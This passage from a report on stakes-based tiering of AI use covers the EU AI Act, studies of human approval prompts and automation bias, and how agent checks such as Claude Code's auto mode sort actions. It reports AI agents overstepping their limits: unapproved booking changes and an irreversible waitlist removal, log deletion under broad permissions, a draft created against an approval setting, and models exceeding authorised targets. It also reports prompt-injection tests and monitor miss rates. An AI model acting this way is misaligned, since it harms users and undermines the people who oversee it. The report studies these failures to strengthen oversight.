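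Other passages in the draft suggest that a summary tool is high-risk. A preparatory output is supposed to be a general input, such as a reference to the relevant law, but a summary concerns one person's case. A tool is also high-risk if it uses the substance of a live case to prioritise issues, and condensing 50 pages means choosing which issues to mention. A cautious maker could therefore classify its summary tool as high-risk, while a competitor with the same tool could cite the Commission's example and call it exempt.

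The basic problem is that the exemption depends on how much a system influences a decision when it works properly. A perfect summary leads to the same decision as the full transcript, so its influence is close to zero. The danger is that an error in the summary can decide the case.

#### A ranking of patients

Suppose a public health service in the EU used the American cost prediction to choose patients for extra care. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential services, including healthcare. The software should count as high-risk even if its maker argues that the score only prepares a list for doctors to consider, because using personal data to predict each patient's health and spending is profiling.

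So the Act treats this ranking more strictly than it treats the summary, and rightly, since people further down the list may never get a second look. High-risk status would also require the maker to examine its data for possible bias, though it might still miss the problem with cost.

The profiling exception doesn't cover every system that controls which cases get attention. The draft exempts software that uses public, objective criteria to assign visa files to staff for administrative handling. An AI system for that job could lose files much as the VA's software lost orders. It wouldn't be profiling, because it wouldn't evaluate anyone, and its maker could reasonably call the task narrow and procedural.

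A summary tool like Annie would take the other route into the high-risk tier, which depends on whether it needs a third-party conformity assessment as a medical device. Article 6(3) wouldn't come up, because summarising a patient's letters for a doctor isn't generally an Annex III use. If the maker can sell the tool as Class I, it doesn't need the assessment and stays out of the AI Act's high-risk tier. Europe's Rule 11 puts most software that informs medical decisions in Class IIa, which does require the assessment. A tool in that class is high-risk under the AI Act, although the device rules treat it as only medium-risk. One judgement about the tool's intended use can therefore remove safeguards under both the device rules and the AI Act.

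#### When the rules apply

None of this has been tested in practice. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the burden on companies partly to delays in preparing the technical standards they were meant to follow.

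The guidelines aren't final either, so the Commission could still change the example about summaries. It published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### Whether people make fewer mistakes

People also leave things out of notes, copy old errors and send forms to the wrong place. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaces, using it for routine tasks should make the decisions that depend on them safer, and a ban would do harm. A good summary might also help a tired official notice a detail in a long document that they would otherwise have missed. This is a serious objection to treating every AI error as an extra risk, and only some of the studies can be used to answer it.

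For comparison, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write the notes in one of their experiments. These notes had slightly more invented statements than the model's but fewer omissions. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each. The notes in their own study averaged about 0.4 inventions and 3.8 omissions each across all 18 experiments. These figures look slightly better than those for the human-written notes, but the comparison is loose because the two studies may have counted errors differently.

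*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared the notes that emergency doctors wrote for the next team with notes from a model. Reviewers scored both out of five, and the doctors scored higher on every measure. The doctors averaged 4.90 for correctness and 4.50 for patient safety, while the model averaged 4.52 and 4.06. AI did better in a study of clinical summaries by Van Veen and colleagues, which *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites. In that study, 45% of the model's summaries were as good as those of medical experts and 36% were better, while the experts did better in about a fifth of cases.

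In medicine, models and people seem to perform about equally well, though which does better depends on the task and the model. Newer models may well be ahead.

The Home Office pilot used a comparison group only to measure speed and the quality of decisions. Nobody counted what officials miss when they read a transcript themselves, so there is no human figure to compare with the 9%. The London case is a single incident, so it can't show whether Annie makes more mistakes than the staff who would otherwise summarise letters, although even a tired receptionist would be unlikely to invent a hospital in "Health City".

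If the model makes no more errors than officials do, that is a good reason to use it, but the upstream task is still not low-stakes, because the asylum decision is just as serious whoever wrote the summary. If officials also miss one important fact in every eleven interviews, the department has a reason to check their reading too.

Errors from software can also be more alike than errors from people. A hundred doctors who judge need for themselves will make different mistakes, some of which will cancel out. The cost prediction made the same mistake about Black patients at every hospital that used it in the same way. Software can therefore have the same average error rate as doctors and still produce a much worse result for one group.

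The VA's leaders said the main reason for unfilled orders was human error, such as a doctor entering the wrong data, and they wanted a comparison with the old records system. The VA Office of Inspector General rejected this argument because the old system blocked invalid orders and warned the doctor who entered them. Doctors may have made just as many mistakes before the change, but they found out immediately and could fix them. A fair comparison between AI and human work should therefore count the errors that remain when someone relies on the result, as well as those in the first draft.

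## Whether human approval protects the high-stakes tier

Most schemes rely on a person to keep the top tier safe. The six security agencies, for example, ask for someone to approve each high-stakes action by an AI agent. This works only if *c(t)*, the share of errors that a reviewer catches, is high in that tier.

Human review of an AI agent's work usually takes the form of an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. The best measurement of how well people use these prompts comes from a company that was about to stop relying on them.

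### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software for developers. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that most subscribers would no longer get a prompt for each action by default, and that a model would check the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind this decision.

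A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the prompt's text had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check did equally well throughout.

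The testers also added almost nothing to the check. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. If either could have vetoed a command, 943 would have been stopped, compared with 937 by the check alone.

Fatigue can explain only part of this, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some of the later decline may also reflect differences between testers, since those who get through 50 prompts in a session may be less careful to begin with.

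The experiment probably makes developers look worse than they are. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a database was destroyed. A developer whose job depended on the code might read more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the command was chosen to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prefer the automated check, since it reports that business customers who adopt it complete about 25% more code changes. And the main comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. Still, to match the check, real developers would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

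### What happens in real use

Anthropic's usage data suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that rate alone can't distinguish a careful user with a good agent from someone who never reads the prompts. If only one prompt in a hundred asked for something unwise, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%.

Other behaviour suggests that many users find the prompts a nuisance. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

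The company also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated how bad each harmful action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with the automated check, 2.4% did.

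These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which aren't a random sample. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, five of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged 80 manual sessions and 200 automated ones, including all the harmful ones. The shares would be about 6.3% and 2.5%, although the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic drew the sessions only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

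Developers' accounts help explain the low catch rate. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee said there was "no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so developers probably review requests less carefully than these figures suggest.

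Even refusing a request may not prevent what the user meant to refuse. One interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and tried another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Agents are supposed to look for alternatives when someone blocks a step, but a prompt about one command gives the user no way to rule out the whole approach.

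### Experts who know the AI can be wrong

Reviewers may be least careful when clicking through commands. A doctor considering a diagnosis has more training and more time, and is used to being responsible for the result. Researchers have tested whether doctors also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. One group saw the model's advice unaltered, and the other saw it with errors that the researchers had deliberately added in three of the six cases.

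| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, its reasoning score was about 28 points lower on the other three.

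But not all of that drop is automation bias. A doctor who followed all the good advice and rejected all the bad would get useful help with six cases in the first group but only three in the second. That doctor would probably score lower in the second group without ever being misled. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the loss came from bad advice and how much from the absence of good advice.

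A later trial avoids this problem because everyone got flawed advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a green, amber or red rating averaged from three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

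So showing reviewers where to look can help them do better. The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the lights and how much from the general accuracy figure. The lights also work only if the other models detect the error, and different models can miss the same errors. Half the advice in this trial was wrong, far more than a doctor would normally see. If the lights were nearly always green, they might lose their effect, as the approval prompts seem to.

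The way an AI system explains itself also affects how well people judge its advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists' accuracy improved most when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong advice when it gave a list of possible diagnoses. A list may therefore not encourage people to think, although American regulators long preferred lists to single answers because lists seemed to invite thought.

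### How routine use can weaken the reviewer

Reviewers also need the skill to recognise mistakes, which people normally acquire by doing the work. If an organisation hands its routine tasks to AI, staff get less practice and may become worse at reviewing serious cases, or at handling them alone where the scheme bans AI. Using AI in the low tier could therefore gradually harm work in the high tier, even if no AI error spread from one to the other.

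The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI tools can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, a relative fall of about a fifth.

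*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls the Polish result an early signal and found no other direct evidence that using AI makes doctors perform worse when they work without it. The Polish study wasn't randomised, so the season, a trend or a change in the kind of patient examined without AI could account for some or all of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

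| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors in the Polish study were using AI on some patients and not others during the same period, while those in the Norwegian study had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That is reassuring for a hospital that drops its AI tool, but less so for an organisation that sorts tasks by stakes, because its staff use AI on routine tasks and work unaided on serious ones in the same week, which is closer to the Polish situation.

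The Norwegian result has other limits. The tool didn't help experienced doctors, perhaps because they paid it little attention, and people are unlikely to grow dependent on something they ignore. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The results are stronger evidence against a large lasting loss among the experienced doctors than against a small one.

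People who are still learning may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a Python library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on what they had just done.

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. They finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The widest gap in scores was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which is what a person reviewing an AI's work most needs to do. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned to do this by making and fixing more errors.

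Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who only asked conceptual questions, or who asked the AI to explain the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more. Those who handed over the coding or relied on AI to fix their mistakes averaged below 40%. But each group had two to seven members, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked for concepts and explanations.

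The quiz came minutes after the task and tested a new skill, so the trial can't show whether experienced programmers lose what they already know. It does suggest a problem for future reviewers. A firm that gives juniors' simple work to AI saves money now but may find in ten years that few of its senior staff can tell when the AI is wrong. Having juniors do some routine tasks by hand might prevent this, though none of these studies tested how much practice is enough.

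### Whether fewer reviews would work better

These results count against human approval as agents commonly use it, but they also give a reason for tiering. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and a developer spends three seconds on each request. The developer spends ten minutes a day on approvals, nearly all of it on harmless actions. If the agent asked only about the four actions that could do lasting damage, the developer could spend two and a half minutes on each in the same ten minutes. Fewer, larger and better-timed reviews might therefore work even though constant prompts do not.

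Some evidence supports the idea that human approval protects high-stakes work. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole piece of work before starting it, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People evidently read the plans. But users may reject a plan because it is clumsy or based on a misunderstanding of the request, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they approve.

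People also seem to be more careful when they can see that the stakes are higher. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. The researchers suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and should give a stronger warning or ask for a second confirmation if it can't.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that decides when an agent should pause so the user can check its work. Checking every step wastes the user's time, but if the user checks only at the end, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. The model weighs the time a check takes against the time the user would expect to lose by finding an error later.

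In a test with 48 people, checks placed by the model cut task time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because people had to think about only the latest steps. Almost all the benefit came from tasks with an early error, which took about 29% less time. When the error came late, the extra checks added a little time. However, the study counted only time, and a schedule that minimises time might skip a check before a rare but disastrous step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

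The main evidence against the argument comes from an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Each participant used one of three permission systems.

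| How permission worked | Average prompts | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The second system is close to what an advocate of fewer prompts would want. The model let eight harmless actions through without a prompt and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested actions, to the person. People still approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time. Nearly halving the number of prompts didn't make them more likely to refuse, though the session lasted only about 11 minutes, which gave them little time to get tired.

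The third system was a small tiering scheme in which participants could allow, forbid or require a prompt for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose a prompt for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 at the time. The rules that forbade a category stopped all 31 unrequested actions they covered.

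People stopped far more in Yan's study than the 13.6% in Anthropic's, and the set-up may explain why. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants met one every few minutes at most. The prompts also described each action in plain words, which are easier to judge than a line of code. But many of these actions were fairly harmless, and some people may have approved them because they wanted a lounge pass. Approvals in this study weren't always mistakes, so they are a poor guide to how people would treat a request to delete a company's records.

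Together, the studies suggest that cutting the number of prompts is not enough. The reviewer also needs to understand what the action would do and have some reason to suspect that it is different from the others. Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This seems sensible, since a developer who knows that a change could bring down the company's website has a good reason to read it closely. But nobody has shown how many bad changes this review would catch.

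No experiment has directly compared approving every command with approving a plan at the start and then only the steps that can't be undone. Researchers could give developers the same agent on their own projects and assign half of them to each kind of review. They would insert the same fake dangerous actions for both groups, then count how many each group stopped and how many safe actions it refused.

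An organisation can test its own reviewers without waiting for that study. It can occasionally slip harmless imitations of dangerous requests in among the real ones, as Anthropic's vendor did, and record how often reviewers refuse them. If reviewers stop only one in seven, approval removes about a seventh of the expected harm from such requests. It would then be safer to block the agent entirely from actions that could do grave and permanent damage.

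## How AI agents' actions are sorted by stakes

An organisation has to identify an agent's most dangerous actions before it can block them or send only those to a person for review. Agent makers therefore rate single actions, such as deleting a file, as well as whole jobs, such as tidying up a server.

### Why schemes rate single actions

Even a task that almost anyone would put in the lowest tier, such as booking a gym class, can include a harmful step. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

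A permission that covers a whole job can also be too broad. In one scenario from the six security agencies' guidance, published by the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation lets an agent change files anywhere on its devices so that it can install updates. Someone outside the IT team asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because the permission it needs for the patch also lets it delete the logs. The agencies want a person to approve any request to delete logs, whatever job it is part of.

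The agencies rate actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility often separates actions that otherwise look alike. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, contrasts drafting an email with sending it to someone outside the organisation. The user can delete a draft but can't take back an email that someone has read. The paper also considers how easy the result is to verify, because work that is hard to check needs more supervision.

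Likelihood is the hardest of the three to judge, since an agent may never have taken exactly the same action before. Whether the user asked for the action is a useful clue. When a user names the folder to delete, the deletion is probably what they wanted, but an agent that chooses the folder itself may choose the wrong one.

Anthropic graded harm in flagged Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10 that combined impact with reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

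Irreversible actions seem rare. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its model Claude to classify 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through its public API. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some kind of safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. If the 0.8% figure is right, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about once in every 125 actions.

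These estimates are rough because Claude assessed each action in isolation and couldn't distinguish real actions from tests. Anthropic also found that it often reported human involvement where there was none. Nearly half the actions were software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher for an agent that handles payments or customer email.

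Sorting actions by reversibility also misses some harm. Looking up a medical record leaves nothing to undo, but the wrong person may read it. In the same study, Claude's risk ratings on a ten-point scale averaged 4.4 for retrieving and displaying patients' medical records and 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications.

### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode, the automated check that now replaces most approval prompts in Claude Code, is a working scheme of this kind. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it sorts each action that the agent proposes into one of three tiers:

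- **Actions that can't change anything**, such as reading a file or searching the code, run without a check. So do actions that the user has chosen always to allow.
- **Edits to files inside the project folder** also run without a check. Programmers normally keep these files under version control, which stores earlier versions, so they can review a change and undo it.
- **Everything else** goes to a separate model. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

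Auto mode sets aside a user's "always allow" rule if it is so broad that it would let the agent run any code. Anthropic found that nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to let shell commands through, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

In the last tier, the separate model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block the action when in doubt. If it would block the action, it goes over the same information again and reasons step by step before making a final decision. Auto mode limits this second stage to those actions because it is slower and costs more.

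The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic tried including this material, the model got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

The model works from more than twenty default rules. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. An action that matches a rule can still go ahead if a listed exception applies or the user clearly authorised it.

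For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in the code), and the agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, a person has to step in.

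### How often the check is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026. The last two rows give the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through.

| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's wishes | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
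| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose an organisation's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 500 are dangerous. With a false-negative rate of 17%, the check stops 415 of the dangerous actions and lets 85 through. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,500 harmless actions, or 398, so nearly half of its 813 blocks are false alarms.

The first stage alone would let only 33 dangerous actions through, but it would block about 8,460 harmless ones. The second stage avoids about 155 false alarms for each extra dangerous action it lets through. A false alarm usually means the agent has to try once more, so this tradeoff is worthwhile if the typical missed action is a deletion that someone can repair, but not if a missed action could destroy a company's records.

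An organisation might therefore want the stricter first stage's decisions to be final for the worst kinds of action. Making its decisions final for every action would be impractical, since a session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions.

The 17% is also imprecise. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%, so in the example, anywhere from about 47 to 149 dangerous actions could get through. This range holds only if the 52 cases are typical. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they don't include overstepping that nobody noticed.

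In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize it to overwrite the code's shared history, and approving one action doesn't authorize every similar action that follows. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

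So the check was better at rating how bad an action could be than at judging whether the user had authorised it. One remedy would be to allow an action that could do grave damage only if the user has named that action, rather than accepting a general request.

#### Later improvements

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the check, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether code is about to go to a private or a public repository and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

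Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic.

The 7% doesn't replace the 17%, because Apollo designed its attacks to defeat the check, while the 52 earlier cases came from an agent trying to be helpful. The 11% that the check missed in the experiment with paid testers came from a third set of commands. To show how much the check has improved at its main job, Anthropic would have to repeat the March test, preferably with several hundred real cases.

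Anthropic also added "hard denies", which are actions the check should never approve, even if the user asks for them. Sending code or passwords to an outside service is one example. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The safety figures it published in August cover only Claude Code. Letting edits run freely makes sense in a coding project because version control can undo them. Email and calendars have no real equivalent to version control, so fewer actions there should be allowed to run freely.

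### Other ways to sort

Auto mode resembles the approval gate described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026). The gate blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a safe list, and refers the rest to a person. Auto mode mostly refers them to a model instead. Huang and Zhou warn that the gate blocks safe actions if its categories are too coarse, and that the categories become a burden to maintain if they are too fine.

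#### Rating the whole agent

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates whole agents. An organisation scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how many people a failure could affect and whether its actions are reversible. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier, and only an agent that scores 1 on all twelve can be low-risk.

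This prevents many good scores from offsetting one serious danger, as they can in a scheme like N12 that trades factors off against each other. In an illustrative example, a decision support system averages only 1.42 but is high-risk because some systems of this type use regulated medical or financial data. ARC also calculates an average, but it never changes the tier, because it can rise above 1 only if some dimension scores at least 2, which already rules out the low tier.

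The rule is so strict that the low tier may end up nearly empty. Of seven example agents, four are high-risk and three are medium-risk, including even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types. Makers of medical software have the same complaint about Europe's Rule 11.

The scores also depend heavily on who assigns them, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, yet they give their example of one a 1 for authority to act. Their rubric defines a 1 as "read-only or advisory" and a 3 as full authority to execute transactions. A 3 would move the agent from medium to high risk.

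A rating like this can help an organisation decide whether to deploy an agent and how closely to audit it. The organisation still needs action-level rules to decide which payments the agent may make.

#### Letting users set permissions

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 proposed systems that adapt an agent's permissions to each user. They found that designers had three main aims: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. No system achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

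Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The agents mostly either asked for approval constantly or left decisions to a model that users could hardly see or control. In the Claude chatbot, for example, they set an action to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. When asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

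Creating a draft is low-stakes and easy to undo, so a sensible scheme might well allow it. But these users had asked for a stricter rule, and the only way they could find to enforce it was to block the tool. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a clearer arrangement, with an automated reviewer that was off by default and that users could turn on only for all tools at once.

#### From fixed confirmations to judgement

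OpenAI's earlier agents relied more on fixed tiers. The *Operator System Card* describes a browser agent that refused high-risk tasks, asked for confirmation before critical actions, and had monitoring systems for other threats. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, came out in July 2025. According to PC Gamer, it asked before making purchases, needed the user to watch while it sent email, and refused bank transfers.

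GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in 2026, can ask the user a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it may make a reasonable assumption about a routine matter, but it waits for a reply on consequential choices, according to Tenten, a site for developers.

OpenAI also reports in the system card that Astra itself is significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or take excessive access. In another test, models faced difficult or impossible tasks that might lead them to exceed their instructions. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and that Astra did so in none.

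Better behaviour makes a dangerous action less likely but no less harmful if it happens. Even if a test finds no failures in 100 cases, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two companies' checks. Trajectory Labs ran agents ten times through each of 72 scenarios with malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Anthropic reports that none of the attacks worked against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer.

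Most of that gap came from differences between the models. With no check, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's reviewer therefore prevented more than two-thirds of the successful attacks on its model, while auto mode had very few to prevent. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, so the result may no longer hold.

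### Who should set the tier

The six agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency takes a similar position in its standard for government use of agents, which requires public bodies to assign responsibilities to each agent and make a person accountable for the resulting decisions. Products, however, are leaving more of the actions for a model to judge.

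The two positions are partly compatible, because one model can judge an action that a different agent proposes. The agencies themselves recommend using a second agent to check new tasks against the organisation's policy. In auto mode, Anthropic supplies the rules, customers can adjust them, and a separate model applies them. Astra's approach is harder to reconcile with the agencies' advice, because the agent itself has to decide which choices are consequential.

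Letting an agent rate its own actions is risky because one misunderstanding can cause both the dangerous action and the low rating. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will probably see no reason to ask before deleting it. A separate model may notice the mistake, but the March figures show that it can also misread what the user wanted.

Still, there are good reasons to let a model judge. Fixed rules handle context badly. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, for example, but sending the same code to a public one may be a leak, and nobody can list every such case in advance. Sending every doubtful action to a person isn't a good alternative either, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped so few dangerous commands.

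Anthropic also argues against any legal requirement for a person to approve every action, which it thinks would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in avoiding such a rule, but it offers some evidence. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

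Watching an agent work is useful for edits that someone can undo. It is much less useful for emails, because the agent may send one before the user can interrupt.

The safest compromise is probably to let the operator set a minimum tier for each kind of action, which models can raise but never lower. A company might require a person to approve every payment, forbid the deletion of logs, and let a model judge the rest. Hard denies already work roughly like this. Michael and Roesner also saw ChatGPT refuse to send a harmless email they had asked for, because the wording resembled an attack. They considered this nuisance less risky than Claude's automatic approvals.

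Such minimums needn't bring back constant prompts if irreversible actions are as rare as Anthropic's figures suggest.

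## How an agent's low-stakes actions add up to serious harm

Rating actions one at a time works well when most of the danger in a job comes from a single bad step. A company that requires approval for every payment and forbids deleting logs has dealt with both dangers wherever they arise. But an agent can also do serious harm through a series of actions that each deserve a low rating, or through an action that is harmless in one place and destructive in another.

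An organisation can limit an agent's tasks, actions and access. Task limits determine which jobs the agent may do, for how long and with what budget. Action limits, such as approval prompts or auto mode, determine which steps may go ahead. Access limits determine which systems, data and credentials the agent can reach.

### Small errors over many steps

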